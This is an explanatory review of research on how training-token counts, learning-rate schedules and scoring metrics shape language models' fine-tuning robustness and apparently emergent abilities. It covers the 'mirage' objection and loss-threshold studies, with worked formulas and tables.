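Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the remedy of never lowering the learning rate. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, about 100 times the Chinchilla amount. The model trained without the usual fall in the learning rate scored 1.5 points lower than the best alternative before fine-tuning, but 0.7 points higher afterwards. When they added another 500 billion tokens of higher-quality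 text before fine-tuning, the lead grew to 1.4 points. These leads are small. The experiment also compares learning-rate schedules at one token count, so it doesn't show whether more tokens would eventually do harm.

Watts, Springer and colleagues tried to keep the valley wide with sharpness-aware minimisation. This method moves the parameters a short way in the direction that raises the loss, then uses the slope at that point to update the original parameters. On a model of 60 million parameters trained on 192 billion tokens, it reduced the forgetting caused by fine-tuning on code by 80%. The advantage over standard training grew with the number of tokens. The method roughly doubles the computation for each step, so for the larger OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, they used it only for a final 50 billion. Forgetting after maths fine-tuning was 31% lower than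 with the standard method. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, also got larger gains from fine-tuning when they pre-trained with stronger weight decay, which keeps the parameters close to zero.

These results suggest that the harm comes more from how developers usually train models than from a fixed limit on tokens. They also give less reason to expect the same harm in large commercial models, which use different schedules and fine-tuning and on which nobody has published a comparable test.

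### Is the decline gradual or sudden?

The decline with more tokens is gradual in the small controlled runs. As pre-training gets longer, loss after fine-tuning or added noise falls, flattens out and then rises. The larger the change to the parameters, the earlier the rise begins. OLMo-1B's 2 to 3% drop was also gradual, taking several hundred billion tokens. The word "catastrophic" does not refer to speed here. It comes from catastrophic forgetting, the established name for losing old skills while learning new ones.

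SmolLM3 is the exception. Rofin and colleagues found that its forgetting rose suddenly when its developers began to lower the learning rate. Fine-tuning also changed its internal representations more from that point on, after a long period in which the amount of change had been constant. The checkpoints are about 94 billion tokens apart, so the rise may be more gradual than it looks. Its timing still suggests that the learning rate schedule caused it, not the number of tokens. Lowering the learning rate can therefore produce two misleading steps at once, a rise in the base model's scores and a drop in how well it withstands fine-tuning.

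### Benchmark leaps by closed models

The largest recent jumps in benchmark scores come from closed models, whose developers don't publish token counts, so the scores can't be plotted against training tokens. Even published counts wouldn't isolate the effect of more tokens, because developers have also changed their data, added reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers), given models tools and let them use more compute for each answer.

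EvoLM shows how much later training steps can matter when pre-training is fixed. For the 1-billion-parameter model, increasing pre-training from 80 to 320 billion tokens raised maths accuracy after fine-tuning from 12.1% to 14.1%. Reinforcement learning raised the 80-billion-token model's accuracy to 18.0%. Before reinforcement learning, that model already solved 35.1% of the problems in at least one of 16 attempts, so a system that could recognise correct answers would gain much more from 16 attempts than from four times the pre-training text.

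Open models from different developers also suggest that a token can improve a model much more in one training run than in another. In the developers' own tests, the model described in *ZGCM-1*, trained on 4.2 trillion general tokens and 0.6 trillion specialised ones, had a better average rank on 14 reasoning benchmarks than Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which belongs to a family trained on 36 trillion. The *ZGCM-1* developers also estimate that the usual optimizer needs 1.8 times as many steps as theirs to reach a given loss.

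The leap in scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, for example, is not evidence about the effect of training tokens. The ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026 to test how well AI systems handle unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 0.50% at release, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September.

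Those three scores would form a steep curve if plotted by date, but they can't be plotted against training tokens because neither company has said how many these models trained on. The foundation's September page, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also gives a second score for Astra from the same day, 99.9%, achieved with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The 37-point difference between Astra's two scores came from the software around the model, with no change in its training data.

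## Emergent abilities, and the objection that the metric creates the jump

Two papers from 2022 popularized the idea of sudden gains in language models. Both dealt mainly with larger models rather than longer training, so they provide only indirect evidence about training tokens. In 2023, three Stanford researchers objected that many of the sudden gains came from how the answers were scored. Their argument applies to tokens as well as parameters.

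### Predictable loss, unpredictable skills

Developers can predict a large model's loss fairly well before they train it, but they can't predict everything the model will be able to do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes this contrast and attributes it to the fact that any one task makes up a tiny share of a model's output. The paper compares this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than on average over a season.

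Their clearest example is three-digit addition by GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the full 175-billion model got 80%. Google's models for writing programs improved from 6% to 13% between 68 and 138 billion parameters, after hardly improving over the previous hundredfold increase in size. The remaining example is Gopher, whose MMLU score rose between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters.

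The addition scores meet the definition of a jump, since about 72 of the 80 points come between two neighbouring models. But those two models are 3.75 doublings apart, so a steady climb of 19 points per doubling would have given the same scores. Ganguli and colleagues write that it is unclear when or why abrupt gains happen, and they worry that harmful abilities could appear the same way.

### The definition and some thresholds

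Later in 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and 15 co-authors, collected dozens of such cases, in which scores stay near chance up to some scale and then rise well above it. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. This definition doesn't specify how steep the rise has to be, so it covers gradual rises that start only at larger scales as well as jumps.

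The table gives some of their thresholds and adds the number of training tokens. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

| Ability | First model clearly above chance | Parameters (billions) | Training compute (operations) | Training tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 | 2.3 × 10²² | 300 |
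| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 300 |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 300 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 780 |

The last row shows that a flat curve can mislead. The largest GPT-3 model scored at chance on Word in Context when given one solved example. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested a different kind of model. PaLM-540B later scored above chance without a change to either.

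Two of the co-authors also sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They classed 67 as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly, and 45 as tasks on which no model beat chance. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, some because they had too few questions. They acknowledge that the sorting was partly subjective, because someone has to decide what counts as "near chance".

### What these results say about training tokens

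Unlike the GPT-3 and PaLM models, Google's LaMDA dialogue models were trained on different numbers of tokens at different sizes. The 29-billion-parameter model was trained on 132 billion tokens, the 69-billion one on 292 billion, and the 137-billion one on 674 billion. LaMDA's arithmetic scores rose sharply at 69 billion parameters, but that model had more than twice the parameters and more than twice the training tokens of the 29-billion one. Either increase, or both together, could have caused the rise.

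Chinchilla and Gopher both score far above chance on MMLU and used about the same compute, but Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters. The threshold therefore can't be a fixed number of parameters. Wei and his co-authors also plotted the two families' MMLU scores against perplexity on WikiText103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The curve looked much like the one against compute, because compute and perplexity are closely correlated in these models. They warn that this correlation may not hold for future designs, and that differences in training text make perplexity harder to compare between families. They conclude that emergence probably depends on many correlated variables.

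Eight of the nine BIG-bench tasks on which Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than 20 points are also on their list of tasks that earlier models could not do and that first emerged with PaLM. PaLM and Chinchilla both trained on far more text than GPT-3 or Gopher, so extra tokens are a plausible reason for the overlap.

However, the token count can't be the whole explanation. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, including metaphor boolean and odd one out, PaLM-62B beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA-137B did not, even though those two models had more parameters and used more training compute. GPT-3 had trained on less than half as many tokens as PaLM-62B, but LaMDA-137B had trained on nearly as many. Wei and his co-authors suggest that PaLM's better data and its design, which splits numbers into digits, may have helped.

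In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and his co-authors also predicted that larger datasets and longer training could bring out more emergent abilities in a model of fixed size, but they did not test this.

### How exact match produces a late rise

Most arithmetic tests use exact match, which gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, showed how this rule can make steady progress look sudden. (Schaeffer later led the check of Chinchilla's parameter counts.)

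Let ℓ be the loss on each token of the answer. Because loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the model gets a token right with probability

p = e^(−ℓ)

If the answer has k tokens and errors are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is

p^k = e^(−kℓ)

Exact match measures this chance. Token edit distance counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, which is about k(1 − p). This number falls linearly as p rises, so smooth progress on single tokens also appears as smooth progress in edit distance.

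Schaeffer and colleagues applied this model to the number of parameters, but it works the same way for tokens. In the table, which is an invented example, the loss per answer token is 1.0 after 10 billion training tokens and falls as D^(−0.28), like the data term in the published Chinchilla formula. The loss has no floor above zero because a sum has only one correct answer.

| Training tokens | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
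|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per answer token | 1.91 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Single-token success (%) | 15 | 37 | 59 | 76 | 87 |
| Wrong tokens in a five-token answer | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Five-token exact match (%) | 0.007 | 0.7 | 7 | 25 | 49 |

Single-token success improves most at the start and then levels off, while exact match improves most at the end. Exact match stays near zero as single-token success rises from 15% to 37%, and gains 24 points in the last interval, where single-token success gains only 11.

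### Why the formula gives a delayed rise and not a jump

The exact-match scores in the table don't jump, even with measurements a factor of ten apart. No interval between measurements covers most of the range of scores, and a short calculation shows that this is true for answers of any length.

Write x = kℓ for the loss summed over the whole answer, so that exact match is e^(−x). When ℓ falls as D^(−0.28), the slope of exact match against the natural logarithm of D is

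0.28 × x × e^(−x)

The product x × e^(−x) is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1/e, or about 0.37, so the slope never exceeds 0.103, or about 7 percentage points per doubling of the tokens. A longer answer moves the rise to higher token counts but does not make it steeper. At this rate of improvement in the loss, exact match alone can delay a smooth gain but cannot turn it into a jump.

The metric explains only part of the sharp rise in GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition. Under the formula, scores of 8% and 80% correspond to summed losses of 2.5 and 0.22, an 11-fold drop for 13 times the parameters. That requires the loss on the answers to fall roughly as N^(−0.93), while the size term in the Chinchilla formula falls only as N^(−0.34). At the rate assumed in the table, going from 8% to 80% would take nearly 6,000 times as many tokens. The loss on the answers may still have fallen smoothly,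 and Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim a particular rate, but it must have fallen much faster than the loss on ordinary text.

The formula fits slower gains without any such help. In the run that Yang and colleagues tracked, OpenLLaMA's GSM8K score rose from 2.7% at 200 billion tokens to 10.8% at 1 trillion. The same calculation gives a summed loss that falls as D^(−0.30). Amber's score rose from 2.2% at 200 billion tokens to 9.2% at 1.3 trillion, which gives D^(−0.25). The comparison is rough, because a word problem has many correct solutions and the learning rate changed during both runs, but it suggests that an ordinary decline in loss is enough to explain these two curves.

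### What a small test can detect

A test with 100 questions can't record a score between 0% and 1%. Schaeffer and colleagues call this limit the test's resolution, which equals one divided by the number of questions.

In the illustration, the model trained on 1 billion tokens would almost certainly get none of 100 questions right. The model trained on 10 billion would probably get 0 or 1 right, with 0 about half the time. The later models would get about 7, 25 and 49 right, give or take 3 to 5. From these scores, a researcher might conclude that the ability was missing until somewhere between 10 and 100 billion tokens, even though single-token success had already more than doubled by then.

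The researcher would need about 440 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer from the 10-billion-token model, and about 41,000 for the 1-billion-token model. A computer can easily generate that many sums, but that many exam questions would be hard to get.

Researchers can instead let the model try each question many times. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one such method, PassUntil, as having effectively infinite resolution. The 10-billion-token model would need about 150 attempts per correct answer on average, so researchers could measure its low success rate without writing new questions. Neither remedy changes the underlying curve, which still rises late on an ordinary scale, but both show that its flat part isn't completely flat.

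### The tests on GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's paid service, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After seeing two solved examples, the models had to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers.

With exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits stayed near zero and then rose sharply as model size increased. When the same answers were scored by token edit distance, the scores improved gradually instead. Because the answers were identical, only the scoring rule could have caused the difference.

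They also generated many more questions. On these larger tests, even the smallest model scored above chance by exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^k predicts. This is good evidence that the small models had appeared to score zero because the earlier tests had too few questions.

The evidence for a smooth curve is weaker, because four models can't show much about its shape. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next one down, and the loss on each digit could have dropped abruptly between those two sizes without changing the four edit distances. The formula is also only an approximation, as Schaeffer and colleagues say, because errors in an answer aren't independent. A model that can't carry, for example, may get several digits wrong at once.

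### BIG-bench and the LaMDA models

Many other models with claimed emergent abilities were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that the sharp rise should appear under every reasonable metric if abilities really emerge, but only under certain metrics if the scoring creates it.

They looked for possible cases with a score that divides the range of a curve by its typical step:

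emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared steps)

The sign is positive if the highest result comes from a larger model than the lowest. For the three invented curves in the first section, the formula gives 5 for the smooth gain, 3 for the delayed rise and 49 for the jump. It is therefore good at finding jumps but not delayed rises, which also count as emergent under the 2022 definition.

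Of the 39 metrics they examined, at most 5 showed possible emergence by this score. In Wei's hand-made list, which they also used, emergent abilities appeared under only 4 metrics, and more than 92% of the cases used exact match or multiple choice grade. Multiple choice grade gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise.

The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench uses these two metrics. If most tasks used them, most emergent abilities would appear under them whatever the cause. Some abilities may also look emergent by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations (they give the total as about a million), and noise alone could make a few of them look emergent.

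Schaeffer and colleagues' test on LaMDA does not depend on how common each metric is. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple choice grade rose suddenly. When they rescored the same results with the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, the sudden rises disappeared.

Multiple choice grade can create sudden jumps because it has a threshold. Suppose that, on a question with two options, the probability of the right one goes from 45% to 48% to 51% as a model improves. The grade goes from 0 to 0 to 1, while the Brier score falls gradually from 0.30 to 0.27 to 0.24. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which a benchmark reports how often a hidden continuous score exceeds a threshold, so a gradual change in that score can look like a sudden jump. A whole benchmark jumps only if many questions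 cross the threshold at about the same time. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, they cross one by one and the average rises gradually.

A smooth improvement in Brier score also doesn't prove that a model is gradually learning the task. On two-option questions, a model that assigns 99% probability to a random option each time is right half the time and has a Brier score of 0.49. If training only changes those probabilities to 50% for each option, the score improves to 0.25, although the model is no better at identifying the correct answer.

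Something like this seems to have happened in LaMDA. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* examines the loss on three emergent multiple-choice tasks in an appendix. While accuracy was still at chance, the average loss fell for both right and wrong options, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two averages moved apart only at the scale where accuracy rose, so at least some of the early, smooth improvement was better-calibrated guessing. The gap between the averages is closer to what a test is meant to measure.

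### Making jumps appear in image models

Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent emergence on purpose. They chose image models because, to their knowledge, nobody had reported sudden gains in them.

In one experiment, small networks learned to compress photographs and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly, provided they chose the right cutoff.

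In the other two experiments, networks classified handwritten characters or digits. The researchers imitated exact match by giving a network credit only if it classified every image in a group correctly. Under that metric, scores stayed low and then rose steeply, but they improved gradually when the researchers scored one image at a time.

These experiments show that a metric can make scores rise sharply even when the model improves smoothly, but they don't show how many of the published cases in language models arose this way. Finding out would require rescoring each case, as Schaeffer and colleagues did for GPT-3 and LaMDA.

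### How far the objection reaches

Wei and his co-authors had already considered part of the objection in 2022. They wrote that exact match could make many small improvements look like emergence, and they found that loss on six BIG-bench tasks improved while LaMDA's scores were still at chance. They thought the metric was an incomplete explanation, partly because emergence also appears on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to write a long answer. The Multiple Choice Grade metric has a threshold, however, which partly answers that point.

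They also used partial-credit metrics to rescore three tasks that require written answers, and the sharp rises remained. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that scores on two of these metrics can change abruptly. BLEU, which counts short sequences of words that match the reference answer, gives a perfect three-word answer a score of zero because it contains no four-word sequence. In simulations, ROUGE fell steeply when the error rate per token rose only slightly. Schaeffer and colleagues did not simulate the third metric, BLEURT, so the partial-credit results are still some evidence against the objection.

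Schaeffer and colleagues became more cautious as they revised *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). In the preprint, they called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the published version, they called it "possibly responsible for some" and accepted that some abilities might appear abruptly while others only seem to. Both versions leave open whether language models can have emergent abilities.

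Later summaries sometimes go further. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents loss and token probabilities as following a smooth, predictable power law across scales. But Schaeffer and colleagues assumed such a law to illustrate their argument, and measured only a few models on a few tasks. Some experiments since then, including those in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), have found thresholds even with continuous measures. Others have found that runs with different seeds split into two groups.

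The objection has made it harder to claim a sudden gain based on one graph. Before calling an ability emergent, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends using a continuous score where possible, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, and removing the solved examples from them. It also helps to look inside the model for signs of progress that come before the visible rise. A claim about tokens also needs closely spaced checkpoints and a learning-rate control.

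### When only the whole answer counts

A partly correct answer is often useless in practice. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. If a job takes 20 steps and every step has to succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of jobs. At 99% per step, it finishes 82%. A customer would see a large jump in finished jobs, even though accuracy per step rose by only 9 points.

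The philosopher Havlík (2025) defends discrete metrics in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* He argues that changing the metric does not change whether the model has acquired the ability. This is a good reply to anyone who says that a late rise in exact match is not real. But it doesn't show that anything sudden happened inside the model, since a smooth improvement per step would produce the same late rise.

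A useful ability also may not depend smoothly on the probabilities of single tokens. Slides from a reading group at Stanford (2026) raise this doubt and point out that abrupt transitions are common in mathematics. The arithmetic tests were convenient because the correct answer is one short string and each digit can earn credit. There is no obvious way to give similar partial credit for finding a security flaw in a program.

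Continuous metrics still give better warning of a new ability, but only if someone has picked the right metric in advance. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the Stanford paper doesn't explain which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. "So in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable," she said. A developer could track the loss on correct answers to a test of dangerous skills and see it fall steadily, without knowing how low it must fall before the model can complete the whole task.

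## Models compared at equal loss

Training a larger model and training on more tokens both lower the loss, so loss gives a common scale for comparing models that differ in both. Du and colleagues, at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, used this scale to study emergent abilities. Most of the evidence from 2022 came from comparing models of different sizes. Du and colleagues also varied the number of training tokens, while keeping the training text, tokenizer and network design the same.

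### Long runs and short runs

In their main experiment, the team trained models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each, and one with 32 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens. These runs used 2,000, 500 and 78 tokens per parameter, respectively. The team tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, or roughly 70 times in each of the 3-trillion-token runs.

They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Each run's cosine learning-rate schedule ended at its own token total, so the final checkpoints are finished models. For example, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model six separate times, on 67 to 500 billion tokens.

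The twelve benchmarks cover six kinds of task, each in English and Chinese. The English ones are TriviaQA, HellaSwag, RACE, Winogrande, MMLU and GSM8K. The Chinese ones include C-Eval, which is an exam benchmark similar to MMLU, and a translation of GSM8K.

When Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, the checkpoints of all three large models fell on the same curve. At equal loss, a small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a larger model stopped earlier. The 28 finished models also largely followed a common curve. When the large models' scores were plotted against training compute instead, different sizes followed different curves on most tasks.

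Using loss also reduces the learning-rate problem, because a mid-run checkpoint is compared with other models at its own, higher loss. The 28 finished models are a useful check on this, except on MMLU, C-Eval and both versions of GSM8K, where they all still scored close to chance. For those four benchmarks, the evidence that equal loss means equal scores comes from only three runs, one per model size.

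### A threshold at a loss of about 2.2

Scores on eight of the twelve benchmarks improved from the start as the loss fell. Scores on the other four (MMLU, C-Eval and the two GSM8K versions) stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then climbed gradually rather than jumping. Three BIG-bench tasks from the 2022 list of emergent abilities also began to improve only once the loss was low enough.

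The flat part of the GSM8K curve may not be completely flat. Du and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which measure how consistently scores rise as loss falls and equal −1 if they always do. The correlation is −0.996 on TriviaQA but only −0.804 on MMLU, as expected if MMLU scores fluctuated randomly around 25% for part of the run. On GSM8K it is −0.975, almost the same as on RACE, where scores improved from the start. The models were therefore probably solving slightly more GSM8K problems as the loss fell, even while their scores looked flat, which is the pattern exact-match scoring would produce.

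Du and colleagues use the threshold to redefine emergence. They call an ability emergent if models with a higher pre-training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. With scores rescaled so that chance is zero, they write

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here L is the pre-training loss, η is the threshold, and f rises as the loss falls. Like the 2022 definition, this one sets no minimum steepness for the rise. If f starts at zero and grows continuously, the score curve bends at η but has no step.

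Average loss falls smoothly as training tokens increase, so if scores depend only on that loss, more tokens can produce a sudden gain only if f itself jumps. Du and colleagues found that f bends but does not jump. The bend still makes forecasting difficult, because one could not tell from the MMLU scores of the 28 smaller models that longer training would help.

### LLaMA's curves replotted

Du and colleagues tested the equal-loss result on four LLaMA models they hadn't trained. They read the losses and scores off Meta's published training curves and plotted scores on the six benchmarks against loss. Most of the points fell on the same trend. The exception was LLaMA-65B during about the first 140 billion tokens, a tenth of its training run, when its loss was above 1.8 and it scored lower than smaller LLaMA models had at the same loss.

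The smoothing that Du and colleagues suspect could explain this. If Meta smoothed the scores but not the losses, each plotted score would lag behind the true one, especially while scores were rising fast. LLaMA-65B reached any given loss much earlier in its run than the smaller models, so the lag could have affected it more. But the large model may really have been worse at the same loss early in training. Without the checkpoints, nobody outside Meta can tell which explanation is right.

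The replotted curves don't test the threshold, because Meta didn't publish training curves for MMLU or GSM8K. Du and colleagues also found common curves for the Pythia models on six tasks, but even the largest Pythia model does no better than chance on MMLU or GSM8K.

### Does the threshold depend on the metric?

Accuracy on a multiple-choice question is all or nothing, so the metric objection could apply to MMLU and C-Eval. Du and colleagues therefore rescored the checkpoints on both benchmarks with two continuous measures. One was the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The other was the Brier score, with the squared errors added up over all four options:

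Brier score = average over questions of Σ (yⱼ − pⱼ)²

The value yⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and pⱼ is the probability the model gives to option j. A model that gives every option 25% scores

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.5625 + 0.1875 = 0.75

Lower scores are better. Each of the four letters is correct equally often in both benchmarks, so 0.75 is the best score a model can get without using the question, and Du and colleagues treat it as the chance level. As in the earlier two-option example, a model with a worse score can lower it to 0.75 just by becoming less confident in its guesses.

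The Brier score improved before the loss reached the threshold, but it didn't get better than chance until then. This alone doesn't prove that the models had learned nothing useful for the task, because an overconfident model can score badly even if it has learned something. For example, a model that is always 100% confident and right 40% of the time scores 0 on its right answers and 2 on its wrong ones, for an average of 1.2. The probability assigned to the correct answer is a useful second check, since the same model would average 40% on it. That probability also began to improve at about the same loss as accuracy.

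Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results, where sudden rises disappeared once Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score. They suspect that those scores had been divided by the number of options, because the smallest model would otherwise have done implausibly well on one task. If so, random guessing would score 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest LaMDA model would beat chance on the four tasks shown. Most of the smooth improvement would then be better-calibrated guessing, but this argument depends on their suspicion about how the scores were calculated.

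The rescoring is good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring didn't create the delay on MMLU and C-Eval. It is consistent with the weaker claim that metrics can make a gradual improvement look like a jump, because the improvement after the threshold was gradual. Whether scoring caused the delay on GSM8K is still unclear, because Du and colleagues report no continuous measure for it, and exact match can delay a rise even when the model's answers improve steadily.

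### How many tokens it takes to reach the threshold

Du and colleagues used a scaling law to convert the loss threshold into a minimum model size for a fixed number of training tokens. That size fits the thresholds reported in 2022. They didn't calculate how many tokens a given model needs to reach that loss. The derivation below does so by combining their threshold with the Chinchilla formula.

A model reaches the threshold when its predicted loss equals η:

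E + A/N^α + B/D^β = η

Solving for D gives the number of tokens needed:

D* = [B/(η − E − A/N^α)]^(1/β)

The expression in the inner brackets is the gap between the threshold and the lowest loss the model could reach with unlimited text. Smaller models have a smaller gap and need more tokens. The gap shrinks to zero at

N_min = [A/(η − E)]^(1/α)

A model with N_min parameters or fewer never gets below the threshold, however long it trains.

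The table below illustrates these formulas for η = 2.2, using the published Chinchilla constants, the corrected refit, and newer constants from *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026). The newer constants come from models of up to 600 million parameters trained on the Dolma-3 text collection.

| Parameters | Tokens needed, published constants | Tokens needed, refit | Tokens needed, Dolma-3 constants |
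|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.6 trillion | 26 trillion | 104 billion |
| 1.5 billion | 660 billion | 1.5 trillion | 64 billion |
| 3 billion | 243 billion | 261 billion | 36 billion |
| 6 billion | 130 billion | 109 billion | 25 billion |
| 32 billion | 56 billion | 40 billion | 14 billion |
| Minimum size | 0.34 billion | 0.82 billion | 0.26 billion |

These numbers can't be used to predict when Du and colleagues' models would reach the threshold, because the constants come from experiments with different text and tokenizers. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the columns differ by a factor of more than 20. All three columns predict that a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens and a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion would have passed the threshold, but when Du and colleagues trained these models, both stayed near chance on MMLU and GSM8K.

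Just above the minimum size, a small increase in parameters greatly reduces the number of tokens needed to reach the same loss, but the reduction is much smaller for larger models. With the refit, going from 1 to 1.5 billion parameters cuts the tokens needed by a factor of 17, while going from 6 to 32 billion cuts them by a factor of less than 3.

Small models should also improve more slowly once they pass the threshold. With the refit, the next doubling of tokens lowers the loss by about 0.062 for the 32-billion-parameter model but only 0.016 for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's loss can never fall more than 0.073 below the threshold. If scores depend only on loss, its rise above chance would be slow and limited.

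Other training runs show that the threshold doesn't correspond to a fixed number of parameters or tokens. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) reports that a 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 44.5% on MMLU after 1 trillion tokens, while OpenLLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, scored 43.2% after the same number. Allen-Zhu's models trained on filtered web text that included passages rewritten by a language model, which probably helps explain the smaller model's score. Training it on another trillion tokens raised its score by only 1 point.

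*Diversity or Precision?* (2025) reports results for a mixture-of-experts model with 5 billion total and 0.3 billion active parameters. One version scored 22.7% on MMLU after 125 billion tokens, 27.2% after 250 billion, 29.4% after 375 billion and 29.8% after 500 billion. Two other versions improved similarly. All three rose above chance gradually, and they did so within a number of tokens at which all of Du and colleagues' smaller models were still at chance.

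### Why some benchmarks improve late

Du and colleagues attribute the delay on MMLU to the test's difficulty. RACE gives the model the passage it needs to answer each question, while MMLU requires knowledge tested in school, university and professional exams. Both use multiple-choice questions with solved examples in the prompt, so a general problem with that format should have delayed progress on RACE too.

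However, RACE scores in the Gopher family stayed near chance up to 7.1 billion parameters and rose only in larger models. In Du and colleagues' experiments, they improved from the start, even in smaller models. The benchmark's difficulty can't explain that difference, so the training text or evaluation details must also matter.

The OpenLLaMA and Amber results suggested that answering with a letter may be a skill of its own. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) examined how models process multiple-choice questions internally and found that when the options had unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, some models first favoured A, B, C or D and switched to the unusual labels only in a late layer. Some models that do well on multiple-choice tests also become less accurate when the options are reordered or relabelled.

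The alternative is the cloze format, which scores the text of each answer without listing the options in the prompt. *Arabic Stable LM* (2024) tracked a 1.6-billion-parameter model in both formats during training and concluded that the cloze format was more reliable for measuring progress. In *Models Know Models Best* (2026), one model given ten solved examples scored 81.2% on MMLU when it answered with letters and 58.9% in the cloze format. The MMLU threshold could therefore partly reflect when a model learns to connect what it knows to a letter.

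GSM8K has no answer options, so this can't explain its delay. Exact-match scoring could explain some of the delay. If the causes are different, it is partly a coincidence that MMLU and GSM8K both began to improve at a loss of about 2.2. Testing the same checkpoints on MMLU in the cloze format and measuring their loss on correct GSM8K solutions would help separate these explanations.

### Comparing losses from different models

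The value 2.2 applies only to the text and tokenizer that Du and colleagues used. Suppose one tokenizer's tokens average 4 bytes and another's average 4.5. Two models that predict the same text equally well would then have losses of 2.2 and about 2.5 per token, because each longer token contains more text to predict. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes, but simple stories would still have a lower loss than legal documents.

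Du and colleagues suggest testing all models on one public set of text and adjusting for vocabulary size. This makes the losses comparable, but the result depends on the text chosen. According to *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), using a different validation text can change which of two training datasets looks better.

Developers who repeat data many times also need to distinguish training loss from loss on new text. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found that small transformers' error on new data rose late in training while their error on the training data kept falling. Du and colleagues used training loss, but about 93% of the documents in their corpus never repeated, so overfitting probably had little effect on their results.

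### Tests of the equal-loss result from 2025 and 2026

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints of models with different sizes, designs and training data to see how a model's loss on general text relates to its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had almost no effect on this relationship, and switching from a transformer to Mamba, a very different kind of network, had little effect. The training data had a large effect. Two Llama models with 417 million parameters, one trained on educational web pages and the other on the web collection C4, had the same average validation loss of 3.58. On five benchmarks, the model trained on educational pages had an average loss of 4.04 and the one trained on C4 had 4.78, mostly because of a difference on MMLU.

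This supports comparing models by loss when they share training text. It is weaker evidence about the threshold, because a model can give higher probability to correct answers without getting better at distinguishing them from wrong ones. One of the Mamba models scored at chance on the harder half of ARC, even though its loss on the correct answers followed the usual curve.

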